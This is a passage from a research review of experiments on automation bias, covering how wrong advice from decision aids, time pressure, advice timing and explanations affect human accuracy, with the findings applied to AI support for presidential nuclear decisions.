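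Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) summarise the result in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. When the displays were right, pilots made considerably more correct decisions with either display than with no aid. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The gap in performance between right and wrong advice was greater with the command display. Most of the pilots' errors came from following the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it didn't fit.

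Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in a simulated military command task. They compared an aid that only organised information with three that offered increasing help with the decision. All of them improved decisions when the advice was accurate, but inaccurate advice made decisions less accurate than unaided ones. Manzey and colleagues report that this loss of accuracy was greatest when the aid named a single best decision.

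Both experiments support the claim that a recommendation makes an error more harmful. They also show that an information aid can do harm without recommending anything. A pilot who reads "tailplane icing" on a status display has only one standard response, so the diagnosis largely determines what the pilot does. The same could happen with an information synthesis in the nuclear case. A summary that reported with high confidence that hundreds of missiles were heading for the silos would already rule out many of the options a president might consider.

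Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied the choice of a new route around bad weather, a decision with many more possible answers. One version of their planning tool let people sketch their own routes and worked out the consequences. Another found a route within limits that the user set, and a third proposed a route automatically. When the software's route was poor, people who saw it early were more likely to settle for it and tended to examine the alternatives less thoroughly. The early suggestion affected how they judged the weather as well as which route they chose. A president who asked for a recommendation before the intelligence summary might likewise read the summary differently.

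More recent work complicates the idea that providing information is safer than providing recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for a mission. Different groups received no extra information, a medium amount or a lot. Everyone worked both with and without a recommendation, and both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate.

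People chose faster and more accurately when they had recommendations, and found the system more usable. But they were worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate. They examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation about which vehicle to pick, probably because they had more use for it.

Yet the closer scrutiny didn't lead to better choices. Extra information made people faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust in the system, but it made their choices more accurate only when a recommendation came with it. An organisation that withheld recommendations out of caution could therefore end up with people who trusted the system more but chose no better. However, the average accuracy of choices doesn't show how much harm it would do if people were worse at spotting errors when the system's information was unusually bad.

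### A wrong diagnosis with every kind of aid

In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, the kind of aid made much less difference. Their 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. The researchers trained them for several hours, then divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, one received a diagnosis, one received a diagnosis and a list of actions, and one had an aid that would also carry out the actions once the student approved.

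The aids worked perfectly for 18 faults. They then gave a wrong diagnosis for the nineteenth.

| Aid | Correct first diagnoses while the aid was right | Wrong diagnoses of the nineteenth fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | nearly 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | nearly 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions, carried out on approval | nearly 100% | 5 of 14 |

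All three aids made the students faster and more accurate when working correctly, but each misled a large share of the students when it failed. The differences between the aids were not statistically significant, but with groups of 14, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

The three groups could also be expected to differ little because they all received the wrong diagnosis, and the recommended repairs followed from it. The result might have been different if the diagnosis had been right and the recommended action wrong. The wrong diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, because the icing displays also gave one and the command display still did more harm. The students may also have had more time than the pilots. They typically spent almost half a minute on a fault when they had the diagnosis alone or with a list of actions, whereas a pilot whose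 aircraft is about to stall has to act almost at once.

The students' mouse clicks are more informative than the error rates. On the 18 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, students opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm the diagnosis. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Some of the 11 may have noticed the contradiction and accepted the aid's diagnosis anyway, but others had probably looked at the numbers without taking them in.

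Jovchevski and colleagues draw a moral distinction between two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, someone follows an aid without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, which they regard as a surrender of judgement, someone knows of the evidence and defers to the aid anyway. The students who looked at the contrary evidence but didn't notice the conflict fit neither description well, since they had checked as a conscientious operator is supposed to. A rule that officers must open the raw radar data before accepting a summary would be easy to enforce, but an officer could follow it and still miss a discrepancy between the two.

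Seeing the aid fail helped more than general warnings. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures of the aid affected people's later behaviour more strongly than a run of successes did. In earlier experiments with the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had not seen a failure in training were more inclined to accept a diagnosis without checking it properly.

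Reviews of the wider literature suggest that it matters whether an aid provides information or recommends an action. Onnasch, who worked on the life-support experiment, and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. The losses were most likely where an aid went from analysing information to selecting an action. A 2010 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues likewise found that automation bias tends to grow when an aid recommends specific actions.

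The boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified falls between an information synthesis and an option list in the six steps, so the meta-analysis gives some support to organisations that want to stop at the summary. It provides little evidence about the finer steps after that, because a list of four unranked options and a single recommendation both help to select an action, and few of these experiments compared them directly. The life-support result shows that stopping at the summary offers no protection if the summary is wrong.

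### Twelve injured children

None of these experiments had doctors treat a patient or do anything close to it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test for trauma care, where a team has minutes to decide whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They first asked 19 physicians what they would want from an AI aid. Seventeen wanted it to name the recommended treatment, 15 wanted to see the patient information behind the recommendation, and only three wanted to know how well the model performed.

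The researchers then recruited 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems. All but one were doctors, and 22 were still in training. Each worked through 12 cases adapted from real emergencies at a children's hospital. The team chose cases in which the need for one of the two treatments was uncertain according to a statistical model, because an aid could make the most difference in those cases. A recorded voice took about a minute and a half to report the accident, vital signs and examination findings. The clinician had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to answer, with a clock counting down on the screen.

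Each clinician saw three cases with no aid and three with an information synthesis, which collected the findings on a display as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six cases, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment after the recording ended. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made three of the 12 wrong. They told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

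The analysis excludes one participant who had trouble with the videos, leaving 34 people who each made two decisions per case, for a total of 816. Mastrianni and colleagues compared the aids by odds ratio. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio of 2 would mean that an aid doubled those odds.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? |
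|---|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 | Yes |
| Information alone against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 | No |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 | No |

Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without an aid and roughly two-thirds of the time with recommendations. They took no longer to decide with either aid. The last interval is compatible with recommendations adding nothing or doubling the odds, so the lack of a significant difference between the aids does not show that they work equally well.

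The clinicians gave about half of their first answers before they had heard the examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. The remaining 274 decisions show how they responded to advice they could see.

| What the clinician did | Recommendation was right (203 decisions) | Recommendation was wrong (71 decisions) |
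|---|---|---|
| Already had the right answer and kept it | 88 | 29 |
| Already had a wrong answer and kept it | 51 | 26 |
| Switched to the right answer | 15 | 1 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 15 | 2 |
| First answered after seeing the advice, correctly | 29 | 6 |
| First answered after seeing the advice, wrongly | – | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |

When clinicians started with the right answer and received wrong advice, they switched to a wrong answer in only two of 31 decisions. That is reassuring compared with Skitka's students, who followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Under-reliance was more common among the clinicians, who kept a wrong answer in 51 decisions when the correct one was on the screen.

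People who had not yet answered seem to have been more susceptible to wrong advice. They made twelve decisions after receiving it, and half of those decisions were wrong. Twelve decisions are far too few to support a conclusion, but the president's position is closer to theirs, because the commander's recommendation arrives before the president has begun to deliberate. A clinician who had listened to the case for 90 seconds already had an opinion with which to resist the advice.

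It is less clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. The column for right advice shows 15 switches to the correct answer and 15 away from it. If these figures are correct, changes of mind did not improve accuracy overall when the advice was right. The second 15 may be a mistake, though, because the entries in that column add up to three fewer than the total.

The two displays were the same until the recording ended, yet among final answers that clinicians chose while it was still playing, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. These figures leave out clinicians who changed their minds later, but about as many of them had abandoned a right answer as a wrong one, so their omission can't explain the gap. Chance may account for part of it, or clinicians may have listened differently when they expected a recommendation. Mastrianni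 and colleagues also found that whether a recommendation was right had no significant effect on whether the clinician was right. If clinicians had been using the advice a great deal, wrong recommendations should have made them less accurate.

The clinicians' comments afterwards were consistent with this uneven use. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician valued being made to stop and think even when the AI was wrong. One surgeon in training expected to be more afraid of contradicting the system in real life, because they assumed its makers had trained it to the best standard. Several worried that colleagues or lawyers might hold it against them if they overrode a recommendation and the patient did badly. Participants in an online experiment don't face those consequences, so it may well underestimate how often clinicians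 would defer to the system in practice.

### When the advice to doctors is wrong

Wrong advice has done more harm in other medical experiments. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, and the less experienced ones were more likely to follow them. A radiologist who sees the AI's category next to the image gets the advice at the start, whereas the trauma clinicians got it at the end. The radiologists may also have had less evidence to check the advice against, because they had only the image they were struggling to interpret.

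Errors in a language model's advice can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, while the others scored about 85%. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone. But it suggests that a course on the weaknesses of AI is not enough to protect doctors from them.

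Software that comments on a doctor's own ideas, instead of recommending a diagnosis, might avoid this problem. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, tested this approach on cases of broken forearms in children. One version of the system recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and argued for them, while the other gave feedback on hypotheses that the user chose to test. The system's treatment advice was wrong in a quarter of the cases. The study found no significant difference between experts and novices in how the choice of version affected them, but with 11 doctors and 10 students it had little chance of detecting one. In the cases with wrong advice, the trend was for novices to cope worse with the feedback version. This is only weak evidence, but feedback on a hypothesis may be of little use to someone who doesn't know which hypotheses to test.

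Most of these experiments compare people who have an aid with people who don't, but not with the aid deciding alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compares all three. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and to beat both when people were better than the AI.

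The trauma experiment shows the same pattern. The researchers set the recommendations to be right 75% of the time, and the clinicians who received them were right in about two-thirds of their decisions. They would have scored higher on those cases by accepting every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues drew on experiments published up to mid-2023. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so a person's corrections probably now make the result worse in more decisions.

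This result doesn't justify automatically accepting an aid's advice in a nuclear decision, because the experiment's designers knew the 75% figure and a president would have no comparable one. But it does challenge the assumption that a human decision-maker is a safeguard by default. A person improves on a good aid only by rejecting more of its mistakes than of its correct answers. The trauma clinicians rejected nearly all of the wrong advice when they had started with the right answer, but they also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

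## Experiments on advice under time pressure

Time pressure could make people rely on advice more or less. Checking advice takes time, so someone in a hurry might accept it unchecked. But absorbing advice and changing one's mind also take time, so someone in a hurry might keep their original view. To find out which happens, researchers have to vary the time available while keeping the task and the aid the same. Those who have done so have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things and showed the advice at different moments.

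### Pathologists with ten seconds

The best evidence that a deadline raises reliance comes from people doing something close to their own job. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only on samples with enough tumour DNA, and pathologists usually judge it by eye. The experts first assessed 20 images alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and the rest had no time limit. The AI was a real image-recognition model, very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

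Reliance, measured on a scale much like the weight of advice, rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant but small difference. An expert whose own figure was 40 points from the AI's would have moved about 22 points towards it with the countdown and just under 20 without it.

Relying more on a fairly good AI aid may be a sensible response to having less time. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. The countdown therefore increased their average error by 1.7 points without the AI and by half a point with it, though the difference between those increases could be due to chance.

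Rosbach and colleagues looked for harm by counting the cases in which an expert had been right alone and then followed the AI to a wrong answer. They called an estimate right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. There were 38 such cases among 560 aided estimates, 19 with the countdown and 19 without, so the deadline did not make them more common. The errors in these cases may have been larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. But the researchers didn't test this difference for significance, and it could easily have arisen by chance, because the errors within each set of 19 varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 20 points.

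Two other papers analyse the same experiment and so don't count as independent confirmation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, estimated how strongly the experts' final figures depended on the AI's figure and on their own earlier one. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Each step up a four-step scale of experience lowered the weight on the AI's figure by about 0.06, about as much as the countdown raised it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) adds that the countdown hardly changed the experts' confidence in their aided answers, which went from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

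All these measures compare an expert's aided estimate with one from two weeks earlier, but people who look at the same image twice often give different figures even without the AI. Hurried estimates are less consistent, so a hurried first estimate is a poorer guide to what the expert would have said without the AI. This inconsistency could account for some of the apparent shift towards the AI.

### Suitcases and hidden letters

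Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found clearer harm from time pressure in a different task, according to the summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

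Two studies by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey point the other way. Manzey also worked on the life-support experiment. In the first study (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), people screened X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds each, working alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. People with a good aid often do worse than the aid would by itself. If time pressure made them rely on it more, that gap should shrink and their scores should go up.

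The participants' scores did not go up. When the advice came before they inspected the X-ray, they did worse with less time, whether or not they had an aid. When it came after their own inspection, only those without an aid did worse with less time. In both experiments, the aided participants mostly did worse than the automation did on its own.

Later researchers have read this study in opposite ways. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on an aid when time is short, while Salatino and colleagues cite it as showing that hurried people agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions could be true. If hurried people decide more haphazardly, they will reject more good advice and accept more bad advice. Most of a reliable aid's advice is good, so total reliance would fall even as over-reliance rose.

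In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters hidden in a simulated medical image. Having less time made people less accurate when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. The researchers also tracked the search with the mouse, and found that people searched less when time was short and also when they had the aid. They concluded that participants were following the aid without checking it thoroughly. Skipping the search barely lowers accuracy if the aid is nearly always right, so the accuracy scores could not show the danger of relying on it unchecked. The study is good evidence that an aid can protect people from the effects of a deadline, but not that they keep checking it.

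Time pressure may also make little difference to people who would not have checked the advice anyway. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and let some of them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, which had no time pressure, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. In the second, which added time pressure, correct answers from the chatbot offset some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but wrong answers lowered accuracy whether or not people were hurried.

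### Replanning a missile strike

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, used a military task to test their prediction that planners would rely more on software under time pressure. Their 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched Tomahawk cruise missiles on several ships to a list of missions. They could do this by hand or ask the software for a complete plan, which always obeyed the fixed rules about warheads and navigation equipment but was usually not the best plan available.

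In one version, participants had five minutes to plan. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of using the software more often were about twice as high in the second version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of the plans nor the sequence of steps people used to build them differed significantly between the versions.

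Boussemart and colleagues regard this as support for their prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because people can ask for a plan without accepting it. The new orders also gave people a second planning problem, so they had more occasions to use the software even if they didn't feel rushed. A third version, with new orders and plenty of time to respond to them, would have separated the effect of time pressure from the effect of the extra planning.

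In interviews afterwards, several participants said they had been under too much pressure to think of using the software after the new orders, and realised too late that they should have. Others refused to use it because they knew its plans were not optimal. The best result in the hurried version came from someone who trusted the software, asked it for a plan and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. A deadline can evidently stop people from using an aid as well as from checking it, especially if the aid does nothing until someone asks. A president with a search tool for the option book might never think of the question that would bring up the right page.

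Salatino and colleagues also expected time pressure to increase reliance. In their experiment, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators deciding whether to attack. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds for each decision, and in some blocks an AI gave a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers report that the share of attacks depended on the type of scenario, with no effect of the time limit or the AI. This is not strong evidence against their prediction, because an AI that recommends attacking in some cases and holding back in others could have more influence under time pressure without changing the total number of attacks.

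The participants felt slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had four. These changes are small, but they bear on the argument that a person who makes the final decision remains accountable for it, because someone can be fully accountable formally and still feel a little less responsible when an AI gives a recommendation.

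### What comes first

The order of events may explain part of the disagreement. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. An AI's prediction appeared together with the student's details, and participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. They reversed a correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases, so that participants had a reasonable chance of noticing the mistake.

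Participants rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about a tenth of the time, however long they had, although the AI was wrong in about seven of them. More time helped people catch only the errors they already knew enough to recognise.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall accuracy was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time, but people who also knew the AI's confidence became better at rejecting its incorrect low-confidence predictions. This is useful only if the AI's confidence is low when its predictions are wrong, because people would give the least scrutiny to a high-confidence error, such as one about a missile attack.

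Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer a spatial reasoning or counting question by themselves, then see an AI's suggestion and give a final answer. The researchers varied the time for each phase. The longer people had for the final answer, the more likely they were to follow the AI. The effect of more time for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answer.

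Extra time therefore made people follow the AI less in one experiment and more in the other. Anchoring could explain both results. On this account, people start from the first answer they have and adjust it step by step until it seems good enough or time runs out. Suppose an officer would estimate 20 incoming missiles from the raw reports, and the aid estimates 60. If a deadline leaves time to adjust only a quarter of the way towards the other figure, an officer who starts from the aid's estimate ends at 50, while one who starts from their own ends at 30. With enough time to adjust halfway, both end at 40. Anchoring would therefore lead people with more time to follow the advice less if they saw it before making their own estimate, and more if they saw it afterwards.

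*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) directly compared showing AI advice before and after people gave their own answer. Online participants played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. People under time pressure saw a clock and had a recommended limit of 60 seconds, plus 20 seconds to revise their answer if the advice came second. They could exceed both limits. Choosing the best medicine scored 1 and choosing an acceptable one scored 0.5.

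These are the results of their second experiment, in which 316 people worked either with the clock throughout or without it:

| When the advice came | Score without clock | Score with clock | Seconds per puzzle without clock | Seconds per puzzle with clock | Over-reliance without clock | Over-reliance with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Before an answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
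| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Over-reliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people accepted. When the advice came first, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points, as anchoring would predict. Yet people were 14 seconds faster than those who saw the advice second, and nearly as accurate. Over-reliance did little harm because an inferior medicine still earned half the marks and because time pressure had greatly lowered the scores of people working alone. The same behaviour would be much more harmful if a wrong answer were catastrophic.

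Swaroop and colleagues had found a smaller effect of time pressure in their first experiment, where 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without it. Over-reliance on advice that came first was 51% without time pressure and 56% with it, not a significant difference. Once people had worked under pressure, they kept their hurried habits when the time limit was gone. The experiments on pathology, luggage, visual search and drone strikes may therefore have underestimated the effect of a deadline, because they also had the same people work with more and less time. Similarly, a president who had rehearsed only the ten-minute case in military exercises might hurry in a crisis that allowed hours or days.

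Sorting the experiments that measured reliance by what came first makes the pattern easier to see.

| Experiment | What came first | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | AI's prediction, with the case | People rejected fewer wrong predictions |
| Rosbach and colleagues | AI's estimate, with the image | People gave the AI slightly more weight |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Recommended vehicle | People caught fewer errors |
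| Swaroop and colleagues, advice before an answer | AI's recommendation | People over-relied more in the second experiment |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice after an answer | Person's own answer | No clear change |
| Cao and colleagues | Person's own answer | People followed the AI less |

Although the pathologists had estimated the same images two weeks earlier, few can have remembered their figures, so they belong in the upper group.

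Anchoring doesn't explain all of these results. It predicts that time pressure would lower over-reliance in the alien puzzles when the advice came second, but over-reliance rose slightly. Perhaps people trusted their rushed answers too little to anchor on them. In the luggage study, anchoring on highly reliable advice shown first should have helped people under time pressure, but their scores fell.

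A president would hear the commander's recommendation first, so these results suggest that a tighter deadline would make it more influential. Zhang's thesis on how pilots decide where to divert a flight concludes that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the process. But Swaroop and colleagues warn that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to an AI's. They draw on *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which some participants saw an AI's findings together with an X-ray and others saw them only after making a first diagnosis. The trauma clinicians, who had also answered first, kept most of their wrong answers. A president who had settled on a response in the first minute might be less likely to follow a bad recommendation, but also harder to talk out of a mistake.

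### Deadlines, workload and the effort of checking

People in a hurry are often also doing several things at once, and time pressure is easy to confuse with workload. In a 2012 review whose abstract Ethical Psychology (2026) reproduces, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt list workload, task complexity and time constraint separately among the conditions that affect automation bias. The distinction matters in practice because more staff would help a leader with too many tasks but might do little for one with a single task and little time.

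Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have mostly held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Skitka's students fit that description, since they had a joystick task as well as gauges to watch. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, checked this view against 40 studies, six of them from health care. In each study, people had an automated aid that made errors, but they could have checked its answers and done the task by hand.

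Automation bias also appeared in single tasks. These usually involved diagnosing a problem rather than just monitoring a display, and the aid's answers were hard to check. Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty verification complexity. It may be another reason why the experiments on deadlines disagree. Ten seconds is enough time to spot an error by glancing at one gauge, but not to count hundreds of cells. The effect of a deadline probably depends on how the time available compares with the time a proper check would take. This is a reason to show a president radar and satellite reports side by side, which take seconds to compare, rather than a combined confidence rating that an analyst would have to break down.

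However, complexity and distraction don't always increase automation bias. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students prescribed drugs with software that flagged possible errors. Some of its alerts were wrong, and some errors went unflagged. The students followed wrong alerts and missed unflagged errors, but neither harder cases nor interruptions made these mistakes more frequent. A later analysis found that students who missed unflagged errors had experienced a lower mental workload than those who made no errors. The most likely reason is that checking takes effort, so the students who checked experienced a higher workload. A researcher who measured only workload might wrongly conclude that a heavy load protects people from bad advice.

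The strike-planning experiment combined all three pressures. The new orders shortened the time, added a task and made people discard a nearly finished plan. This is more realistic than a plain countdown, but the result can't show whether the deadline itself was responsible.

### Longer decisions and higher stakes

Most of these tasks lasted less than a minute. The strike planners had five minutes, for a problem that fitted on one screen. A president would have seven minutes, but much more to check. Nobody knows whether results from ten-second judgements carry over to a longer discussion in which advisers can interrupt, ask for the underlying reports and disagree with one another. Rosbach and colleagues doubt that their countdown captured even the ordinary pressure in pathology, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

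Most participants were students or lay people on the internet. The main exceptions were the pathologists and the Belgian officers, and only the pathologists were doing work they knew from daily practice. Results for lay people varied widely from person to person. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely in the second half of a session from their behaviour in the first half. The half of their participants who over-relied less did better with advice than either people or the AI alone, even under time pressure, while the other half did not beat the AI. An average across hundreds of people is therefore a reasonable guide for a hospital that employs hundreds of doctors, but a much weaker guide for a decision that belongs to one person, who might be in either group.

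The rewards in these experiments were small: Rastogi and colleagues offered a one-dollar bonus, and the best strike planner won a $60 gift certificate. No experiment has tested a leader who believes that millions of people may die. Research on paramedics gives some idea of what such fear might change. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out the well-rehearsed steps on their checklist, but they performed worse overall, communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. A president has rehearsed less than the warning officers and would therefore depend more on communication, which stress tends to impair.

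## Experiments on pros and cons, option lists and forced reflection

A person with too little time to check an aid's advice might judge it better if the aid also gave reasons. Designers have tried three arrangements: the aid justifies its own recommendation, lists pros and cons for every option while still recommending one, or lists the pros and cons without recommending any. For example, software advising a president might argue only for a limited strike, recommend that strike but also present the case for waiting, or present both cases without choosing between them. Reasons are useful if they lead people to reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

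### Reasons for one recommendation

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites other experiments with similar results. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

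In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the AI named an exit, and some explanations showed the route to it. Checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. In a small maze, the explanation saves hardly any effort because a person can find the way out almost as quickly alone.

On this account, people check advice when they expect the check to be worth the effort. The idea is older than modern AI. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) traces it to work by Todd and Benbasat in the early 1990s, which showed that decision aids change how much effort each way of deciding takes. In simplified form, a check is worthwhile when

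*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *e* is how often the person thinks the aid is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal a mistake, *L* is the loss if the mistake gets through and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose a clerk thinks an aid is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and each uncaught mistake causes 100 minutes of extra work. A check then saves four minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten.

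Under a deadline, checking takes time needed for other work, and a hurried check catches fewer errors. For a president, the possible loss is so large that almost any check would be worth the effort if there were time to finish it.

The account also suggests that the reasons worth showing are those people can check. An adviser can confirm "Both radars show the missiles" with one question, but nobody on the call could check "A limited strike would restore deterrence", even if it is true. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people over-relied less on a language model's answers when the answers listed sources.

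Most written justifications are harder to check than a marked route. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied verdicts, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right in 80% of them. Each participant used all five displays. The figures below average the two groups.

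| What people saw | Correct judgements | Wrong judgements when the AI was wrong | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% | 7 |
| Verdict | 72% | 71% | 6 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 11 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 73% | 72% | 12 |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 75% | 78% | 12 |

People working alone already misjudged 53% of the cases that the AI got wrong, so only the increase above that figure is an effect of the advice. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised the error rate on these cases by 18 percentage points, and adding written reasons raised it by about six more. The reasons also made people reject fewer correct verdicts. These two effects of the reasons roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly, although people spent nearly twice as long on each case.

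More persuasive writing doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language-model explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. People took longer to decide with persuasive explanations, and their decision times varied more, which would be a particular problem under a fixed deadline.

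Contradictions may be more useful than good arguments. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who saw a flawed explanation for a correct answer tried to make sense of it instead of doubting the answer. People were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. This is another reason to keep the satellite and radar reports separate on a president's screen.

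### Evidence for and against every answer

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, wants designers to move away from aids that recommend an answer and then justify it. His 2023 article, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", which shows evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the judgement to the person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool for skin cancer, in which the user picks a possible diagnosis and sees which image features support it and which count against it. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making very large numbers of decisions.

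One way to put a number on a piece of evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the hypothesis were true:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

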